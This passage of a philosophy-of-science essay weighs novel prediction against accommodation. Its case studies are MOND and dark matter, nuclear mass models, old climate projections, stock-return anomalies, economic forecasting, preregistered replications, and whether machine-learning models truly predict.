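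In *Confrontation of MOND Predictions with WMAP First Year Data*, McGaugh set out in advance how he would interpret the third peak. A second peak more than 1.5 times as high as the third would refute cold dark matter. If the third was at least as high as the second, this would favor dark matter, and his earlier success might be "a remarkable fluke". *Did Boomerang hit MOND?*, by Slosar, Melchiorri and Silk, used data from a second BOOMERanG flight and found that the evidence favored dark matter by about 200 to 1. Later satellite data showed that the second and third peaks are about equally high.

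McGaugh had also predicted that stars would form early. Their light would knock electrons off atoms in the surrounding gas, and these free electrons would scatter more of the background light. WMAP's first estimate of this scattering, 0.17, seemed to fit this prediction. He wrote that a value above 0.12 would favor MOND and a lower one would favor dark matter. The Planck satellite later found a value of about 0.05.

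The forecast for the second peak was novel in every sense that philosophers have proposed. It was early, precise and risky, and it contradicted the standard model. But the same calculation got the third peak wrong. A low second peak can result from either no dark matter or more ordinary matter, and the first two peaks were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

McGaugh pointed out that he had used only conventional physics, so he had tested the absence of dark matter rather than MOND itself. A defender of MOND can use this to excuse the third peak, but then the second peak doesn't support MOND either.

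Earlier relativistic versions of MOND had also failed to fit the microwave background and the distribution of matter together, according to *Time evolution of the local gravitational parameters and gravitational wave polarizations* (2023). Skordis and Zlosnik (2020), in *A new relativistic theory for Modified Newtonian Dynamics*, proposed a version designed to fit both, so its agreement with the peaks in the microwave background is an accommodation.

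### New tests

Some pairs of stars orbit each other at distances of several thousand astronomical units, where their accelerations fall below a₀. These wide binaries contain far too little dark matter to affect their orbits, so a departure from Newton's laws would be hard for the standard model to explain. MOND predicts that the stars should move about 20% faster than Newton's laws allow. The figure depends on the Milky Way's own gravity, which weakens the effect. (Milgrom added this influence of outside gravity in 1983 because some nearby star clusters showed less missing mass than his formula implied.)

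The results conflict. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026) reports a departure from Newton's laws in 36 carefully chosen pairs of stars. Within two months, *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) and *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) found none. In July, *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) again reported gravity 1.3 to 1.6 times as strong as Newton's laws predict, which would make the stars move 14% to 26% faster.

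Wide binaries are hard to use as a test because an orbit takes hundreds of thousands of years, while *Probing the nature of gravity in the low-acceleration limit* (2025) notes that the available satellite data cover 34 months. An unseen third star can also make a pair move faster. Until the two sides agree on which pairs to exclude, wide binaries shouldn't count as a success for either theory. MOND has a clearer problem within the solar system. Radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft near Saturn shows no sign of the small departure from Newtonian gravity that the usual versions of MOND imply. Combined with data on galaxies, this is an 8.7-sigma conflict, far too large to put down to chance.

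Large galaxies in the early universe are more encouraging for MOND. In 1998, Robert Sanders used it to predict that massive galaxies would have formed within the first half-billion years, much earlier than the standard model suggested. *Accelerated Structure Formation* (2024) argues that the Webb telescope has now found them. But the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a cosmology on MOND, so the prediction rests on approximations.

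The standard model has a new difficulty with dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe. The model assumes that dark energy's density is constant. The DESI survey tests this by mapping galaxies, whose spacing still bears a faint imprint of the early sound waves. Astronomers detected this imprint in 2005, as the standard model had led them to expect. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) reports evidence of up to 4.2 sigma that dark energy does change. Chance alone would produce a discrepancy that large about once in 37,000 tries, but the strength of the evidence depends on which supernovae astronomers include. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) cites a result of only around 3 sigma, or about one in 370.

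Even if dark energy does change, this wouldn't support MOND, which didn't predict the change. Two well-known rivals could both be wrong, so one's failure shouldn't count as a success for the other.

| Finding | MOND | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds level off in galaxies (1970s) | Built to fit | Halos added to fit |
| Faint galaxies obey the same mass–speed relation (1990s) | Predicted in 1983 | Explained afterwards |
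| Rich clusters need extra mass | Still short by a factor of up to 2 | Fits with dark matter |
| The expansion of the universe speeds up (1998) | No prediction | Wrong, then dark energy added |
| Second peak is low (2000–2003) | Predicted in 1999, assuming no dark matter | Explained afterwards |
| Third peak is high (from 2003) | Wrong on the same assumption | Fits, and expected after the change for the second peak |
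| Massive galaxies form early (Webb telescope) | Predicted in 1998 | Expected later |
| Dark matter particles in laboratories | None expected | Expected, but none found so far |

### Which record is better?

The astrophysicist David Merritt thinks MOND deserves more credit. He argues in *Cosmology and convention* (2017) that cosmologists added dark matter and dark energy only after observations had contradicted their model. Since they can adjust a dark matter halo to fit almost any galaxy, a good fit is weak evidence that the halo exists. In Lakatos's terms, this is how a research programme degenerates. According to the *Annotated bibliography* (2023) of the philosophy of astrophysics, Merritt applied the same terms to MOND in a 2020 book and judged it progressive overall because its early theories had predicted many novel facts, although the latest ones may have done less well.

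His criticism of halos seems right for individual galaxies, but it is weaker for dark matter in general. Neptune was also proposed after a failed prediction, and what mattered was whether the proposal led to anything new. Nobody has detected a particle of dark matter, but its effect on the third peak was something new.

Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, reply that Lakatos's standards count against MOND. They doubt that its various theories form a research programme, because the theories share little beyond Milgrom's formula and some general aims. They also find that the theories are developed by trial and error, without a guiding idea. They argue, and Merritt concedes, that the relativistic versions have not predicted any new fact that observers later confirmed. The best known of these versions, TeVeS, has been refuted. Duerr and Wolf give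 much more weight to scope, and point out that general relativity has passed precise tests over a far wider range.

The first two objections matter little to someone who wants to know how the next galaxy will rotate, since a formula can be reliable without belonging to a research programme. The third matters more, because MOND's confirmed predictions come from the 1983 formula and approximations based on it, so they give little reason to trust the relativistic theories physicists have since built around it.

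Duerr and Wolf add that Lakatos meant his standards only for judging the past, and that a programme's record entails nothing about how likely it is to do well in future. They are right about Lakatos, but a record can be evidence about the future without entailing anything about it. Where the successes came from determines what the record is evidence for.

### Success in one domain

An astronomer who wants to predict a newly found spiral galaxy's rotation from its stars and gas should use Milgrom's formula, even if she believes in dark matter. Duerr and Wolf reject MOND but accept that it predicts better than the standard model at the scale of galaxies. If dark matter exists, galaxies must form in a way that distributes it so that the formula works, and the formula should therefore work for the new galaxy too.

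The standard model's breadth helps her less, because she must first estimate how much dark matter the galaxy has. McGaugh tried this for a giant spiral called UGC 2885. The current estimation method predicted rotation speeds that were far too high, while an older rule of thumb came close, apparently by luck.

For a cluster of galaxies, she should use the standard model instead. She could not have known this from MOND itself, which defines where it applies by acceleration alone. *Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)* (2025) describes how clusters depart from the relation between visible matter and acceleration that holds for galaxies. The formula's limits therefore seem to depend on the kind of system as well, which nobody could have learned by studying more galaxies.

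Suppose that in 1983 she had thought the formula was equally likely to work everywhere or only in galaxies. It would have passed the test in all 153 galaxies either way, so those successes would not have changed the odds, but good measurements of a single galaxy cluster could have.

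## What do counted track records show?

In some fields, researchers score many theories at once, so they don't have to rely on famous cases. An ideal test would start with a large number of theories, all completed by a fixed date. Researchers would record how well each theory fits the facts its author used, and how well it predicts a first batch of new facts and then a later batch. If success on the first new batch predicted success on the later one better than the original fit did, novel predictions would be the better sign of a theory's future success.

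To separate prediction from accommodation, the organizers of the test would show the first batch to a randomly chosen half of the theorists before they finished their theories. The later batch should also resemble the first batch no more than it resembles the old facts. Otherwise, the first batch would be a better guide to the later one whether or not novelty matters. No field seems to have run exactly this test, but several have run parts of it.

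### The masses of atomic nuclei

The closest match comes from nuclear physics. Physicists have measured the masses of about 2,500 kinds of atomic nucleus, but their theories imply that 7,000 to 10,000 kinds exist (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking nuclear energy density functionals with new mass data*). Astrophysicists need the missing masses to work out how heavy elements form. Theorists build models, fit the models' constants to known masses, and calculate the rest. Later measurements show how far off the calculations were.

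Physicists usually summarize a model's errors by squaring each one, averaging the squares and taking the square root. They give the result in MeV, a unit of energy also used for mass. A medium-sized nucleus has a mass of around 100,000 MeV, and a good model is typically off by less than 1 MeV. *An improved nuclear mass formula* (Wang and Liu, 2012) gives the errors of four models on three sets of masses.

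| Model | 2,149 masses known in 2003 | 154 new masses collected by 2011 | 53 new masses from the GSI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-range droplet model (1995) | 0.656 | 0.723 | 0.600 |
| HFB-17 (2009) | 0.581 | 0.693 | 0.582 |
| Duflo-Zuker (1995) | 0.360 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| WS3 (2011) | 0.336 | 0.433 | 0.360 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so their errors on the old masses and on the 154 new ones predicted their order on the GSI masses equally well. The errors on the 154 new masses better predicted the size of the gaps between models. The Duflo-Zuker model's error was 7% larger than WS3's on the old masses, but 44% larger on the 154 new ones and 40% larger on the GSI ones. For all six pairs of models, the ratio of errors on the GSI masses is closer to the ratio on the 154 new masses than to the ratio on the old ones.

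This is evidence in favor of novel success, but there isn't much of it. The six comparisons overlap because they involve only four models, and Wang and Liu built the one that did best. New masses tend to come from the edges of the known region, so the two new batches may have resembled each other. Two of the models date from 1995, so some of the masses known in 2003 were also novel predictions for them. Nobody had fitted any of the models to the 154 masses, so the table can't show whether predicting those masses is better than accommodating them.

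Sobiczewski, Litvinov and Palczewski (2019), in *Detailed illustration of accuracy of presently used nuclear-mass models*, compared ten models' errors on masses known in 2003 with their errors on 219 masses that were new in 2012. They found no clear, strong correlation between the two. Sobiczewski and Litvinov had reported the same result in *Predictive power of nuclear-mass models* (2014). For example, the INM model fitted the old masses about twice as well as the LSD model (an error of 0.30 against 0.62) but did worse on the new ones (0.71 against 0.63).

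That verdict may be too pessimistic. One of the ten models, WS4+, doesn't count because it had already been fitted to the new masses. For the other nine, the correlation between their rankings on old and new masses is about 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from near 0 to above 0.9. The study also includes only one batch of new masses, so it can't show whether success on new masses is followed by success on later ones.

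Sobiczewski and colleagues say that a model has good predictive power if its error is about the same on new masses as on old ones. WS3+, an extension of WS3, does badly by that standard because its error rose from 0.22 to 0.37. But it was still the most accurate of the nine models on the new masses, so a physicist who needs a mass should choose it. The change in a model's error also depends on which nuclei are measured next. *Masses and Deformations of Neutron-Rich Nuclei* reports that the droplet model's error was 15% smaller on 371 new masses than on the ones used to fit it, partly because most of the new nuclei were heavy and the model is more accurate for heavy nuclei.

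Fitting noise, which Akaike's criterion guards against, can't explain much of the loss of accuracy. Duflo and Zuker fitted their model's 28 parameters to more than 1,700 masses, which leaves little scope for fitting accidental errors. A likelier cause is that the new nuclei are unlike the old ones. *Further improvements on a global nuclear mass model* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2011) reports an extreme case. WS3 and Duflo-Zuker fit the known masses almost equally well, but on the energies that 46 superheavy nuclei release when they decay, WS3's error was 0.25 and Duflo-Zuker's was 0.94. Nobody had used these energies to fit WS3. The paper recommends using them to constrain future models, which would probably improve the models, but they would then be accommodating the energies rather than predicting them.

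Modelers can also imitate prediction by leaving data they already have out of the fit. *Nuclear ground-state masses and deformations* (2015) refitted the 2012 version of the droplet model using only masses known in 1989. The refitted model's error on later masses was 0.49, against 0.58 for the 1992 version. The later masses did not affect the refitted constants, but the model's designers had known many of those masses for years and could have chosen their formulas with them in mind.

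WS4, a successor to WS3, is close to being the accommodator in the ideal test, because it was fitted to the masses published in 2012. It still did very well on 66 masses that were new in 2020. *Machine learning the nuclear mass* (2021) gives its error as 0.35, against 0.78 for the droplet model and 0.82 for Duflo-Zuker. On 23 masses measured since 2022, its lead over the droplet model almost disappeared. *Further exploration of the machine-learning-based nuclear mass table* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives errors of 0.75 for WS4 and 0.79 for the droplet model, though the paper's abstract assigns the figures differently and puts WS4 behind both rivals.

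Liu and colleagues also used machine learning to correct the models' errors. The corrected models were off by about 0.2 MeV on masses that they had randomly held back from the 2016 data, but by more than 0.5 MeV on the 23 new ones, which lay farther from the training data. When they combined the four corrected models, five of the 23 results matched the measurements to all three decimal places. With a typical error of almost half an MeV, each such match had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, so some measured values may have been included among the predictions, making the errors look too small.

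*Nuclear mass prediction using bidirectional recurrent neural networks* (2026) compares the nuclear mass model WS4 with a neural network that corrects WS4's results. The network was trained on masses known in 2003. The 292 masses from the next update were used to develop WS4 but not to train the network, and on these the network's error was 0.26 and WS4's was 0.32. On 109 masses from the update after that, the network's error rose by 0.01 and WS4's by 0.04. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate prediction from accommodation, because the network benefited indirectly from the 292 masses through WS4.

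### Old climate projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed, up to 2017. Ten agreed with the observations within the margins of error.

A climate projection depends on an assumption about how much carbon dioxide and other gases people will emit, an auxiliary hypothesis that can't be derived from physics. James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988 projected about 50% too much warming, mainly because it assumed more methane and CFCs than the air turned out to contain. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for such differences, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations. The physics was evidently more accurate than the assumptions about emissions, but someone planning a sea wall needs both to be accurate.

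The early projections were also riskier than the later ones. In 1970 the world had hardly warmed for three decades, so extending the recent trend would have predicted almost no warming. By 2007 the same method would have given a fairly good forecast. The main comparison treats each projection's record as a whole, so it does not test whether a projection's fit to older temperatures or its first years of success better predicted its later accuracy. Many of the projections also cover the same years of warming, so they amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests.

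The good record did not extend to every later model. In a 2022 commentary, Hausfather and several other climate scientists warned that some of the newest models project warming that is too fast. The United Nations' climate panel had already stopped simply averaging the models' projections and was using observed warming, among other evidence, to adjust them. Climate scientists therefore use known facts as well as past forecasts to decide which projections to trust.

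### Patterns in share prices

Finance researchers have published many patterns that seem to forecast which shares will do well. For example, shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for some months. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) compared the profits from 97 such patterns in the original researchers' data with the profits in later years. Average profits were 26% lower than in the original data between the end of those data and publication, and 58% lower than in the original data after publication.

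McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original profit came from overfitting and similar faults. Much of the later fall probably came from investors reading the research and trading on it, which reduced the profits. Unlike Mercury's orbit, which doesn't change when an astronomer publishes a paper about it, a real pattern in share prices can disappear because people have found out about it.

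This design includes all three sets of facts that the ideal test requires. But the main results are averages, so they can't show whether the patterns that did well before publication were the ones that did well afterwards. McLean and Pontiff found that profits fell more after publication for patterns that were originally more profitable, so a very good fit to old data was a reason for caution.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann compared published patterns in stock returns with patterns found by a brute-force computer search. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios and selected those whose link with profits passed a standard statistical test. About one ratio in 20, or 1,450, would pass by luck alone. Yet the mined and the published patterns both kept about half of their profits after the original period. Published patterns backed by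 a theory of risk or market equilibrium did no better.

This counts against Keynes's idea that hypotheses with independent grounds do better, at least in finance, although some of the theories may have been afterthoughts. It isn't evidence against prediction as a sign of a theory's success, because the researchers and the computer had both found their patterns in past data.

### Explaining the economy afterwards

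Economics has fewer successes to count. In *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics*, Northcott reports that forecasts of economic growth more than 18 months ahead do no better than assuming growth will stay the same, and that they have not improved in 50 years. Many economists have therefore aimed to explain events instead. Northcott uses "prediction" only for forecasts of the future.

Northcott objects that explanations are too easy to find. If the dollar rises, an economist can attribute it to interest rates, good manufacturing figures, political trouble abroad or traders taking profits. When a hypothesis H and a rival H* both imply the evidence E, P(E | H) and P(E | H*) are both 1, so E doesn't support one over the other. He argues that usually only a few hypotheses forecast an event correctly, so a correct forecast is better evidence for those hypotheses over their rivals.

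He accepts several exceptions. Known facts are enough if a theory has no plausible rival, as with the German hyperinflation of 1923, which economists explain by the rapid growth of the money supply. They are also enough to set a constant in a theory everyone accepts. Otherwise, an experiment or more detail about the case may settle the matter. If restaurant wages have fallen in one town, for example, it may turn out that a generous owner has retired.

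Whether a plausible rival exists depends partly on which theories economists are willing to consider. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz explained in 1963 how the money supply affects incomes, partly by assuming that people mistake a rise in prices for a real gain. Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer explained the same effect in 2000 while assuming that everyone is fully rational. Both explanations fit the overall figures. Economists who insist on rational agents will consider only the second, so its fit can seem decisive to them. Northcott argues that other economists will often need successful forecasts before they can trust a model.

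His case for forecasts is strongest when they are precise. If hundreds of analysts forecast whether the dollar will rise or fall, many will be right for all sorts of reasons, so one correct forecast does no more to distinguish between their theories than an explanation after the event. That would take an accurate numerical forecast or a long record of correct ones.

### Studies planned in public

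By repeating published experiments, researchers can measure how often one reported success leads to another of the same kind. Choi summarizes several large projects in which fewer than half of the findings held up in psychology and cancer biology, about 61% in economics, and about 70% in experimental philosophy. More recently, the SCORE project tried to repeat findings from 164 papers across the social and behavioral sciences and succeeded with about half.

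These rates count some accommodations as predictions, because researchers can try many analyses, or invent a hypothesis after seeing the results, and still report a successful prediction. Preregistration should make this harder. Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone collects data, should make it harder still, because reviewers later check the finished paper and its raw data against the plan.

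Scheel, Schijen and Lakens reported in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers found support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. The lower rate is a reason to put more trust in a Registered Report's positive result. Suppose true hypotheses pass 90% of the time and false ones pass 5% of the time. By the earlier formula for the share of true theories in a field, about 46% of the hypotheses in Registered Reports would be true, and a positive result would have about an 85% chance of being repeated. For ordinary papers, the same calculation gives an impossible 107%, so their success rate can't reflect a complete record of results.

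The 85% is a calculation rather than a count, and researchers may choose Registered Reports for unusually doubtful hypotheses. Protzko and colleagues seemed to supply a count in 2023. Four laboratories made 16 new discoveries, tested each again in a preregistered study, and then repeated one another's studies. They reported that 86% of the repetitions succeeded and attributed this to rigorous methods, including preregistration.

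This came close to the ideal test, since each discovery was checked against new data more than once. But critics pointed out that the study had no comparison group working without these methods, so nobody could tell whether the methods were responsible for the result. Protzko and colleagues had also failed to preregister their central claim about preregistration. These criticisms led to the paper's retraction. A fair comparison would randomly assign research teams to preregister or not, then repeat all their studies, including the unpublished ones.

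### Do machine-learning models predict?

Engineers call any output of a machine-learning model a prediction, even when the input comes from the model's training data. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) instead apply the philosophers' distinction between prediction and accommodation in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* Training selects one setting of a model's parameters out of a vast number, and they argue that it selects for patterns rather than individual examples. On their view, a correct output is therefore an accommodation to the extent that it depends on patterns in the training data, even if the example is new.

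An image classifier was trained on slides from one Dutch hospital to recognize breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Its score is the probability that it rates a random cancerous patch of tissue above a random healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.98 on slides from the same hospital that were not used in training, and 0.94 on slides from another hospital, which prepares and stains its tissue differently. Pizzochero and Ratti class the successes at the first hospital as accommodations. They class those at the second as a mixture of accommodation and prediction, because the signs of cancer are the same there but the staining differs.

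They also measured how far each new image was from the most similar training images, as the classifier represents them, on a scale from 0 to 1. For slides from the second hospital, the median distance was 0.11 when the classifier was right and 0.19 when it was wrong. The classifier was also less confident about unfamiliar images, even when it classified them correctly. A large protein model's correct answers had similarly low distances. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most successful outputs are largely accommodations, and that models are worst at the kind of success predictivists value most.

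The link between unfamiliar inputs and errors is useful, whatever one calls the outputs. The scale is less convincing as a measure of prediction. Correctly classified images from the two hospitals had almost the same median distances, so the scale barely reflects the change that, according to the paper, makes the second hospital's outputs partly predictions.

The philosophers Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel take a more favorable view of such models and adapt the no-miracles argument to them. In Pizzochero and Ratti's account of the argument, a model would probably succeed if it had captured the patterns in its subject, and probably fail if it had not. Given how often such models succeed, a successful one has probably captured them. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that models never succeed if success means pure prediction, and that if it only means being right about new inputs, training explains the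 success, so there is no miracle.

This reply seems incomplete. Training explains why the classifier does well on slides like the ones it learned from, but it less easily explains why the same settings work at another hospital, since the classifier could have relied on quirks of the first hospital's staining. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that success under changed conditions should raise our confidence in a model. A third hospital considering the classifier should therefore give more weight to the 0.94 than to the 0.98, though only a test there would show whether the classifier works on its slides too.

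In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), Jansen, Clark and colleagues had a language model write thousands of general laws about AI research, then used language models to check the laws' predictions against papers from the following six months. When they asked for novel laws, the later evidence supported 61% of the predictions if the model could consult relevant papers, and 34% if it relied on memory. When they asked for accurate laws, the figures were 90% and 88%. Most of the novel laws remain untested, because only 155 of about 1,600 had any relevant later paper.

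The study varied what the language model could read and judged all the laws on papers the model had not seen, so it did not compare prediction with accommodation. It also used only one batch of new papers, which ended in December 2025. A second test, on papers from 2026, would show whether the laws that passed the first do better than laws that only fit the older literature.
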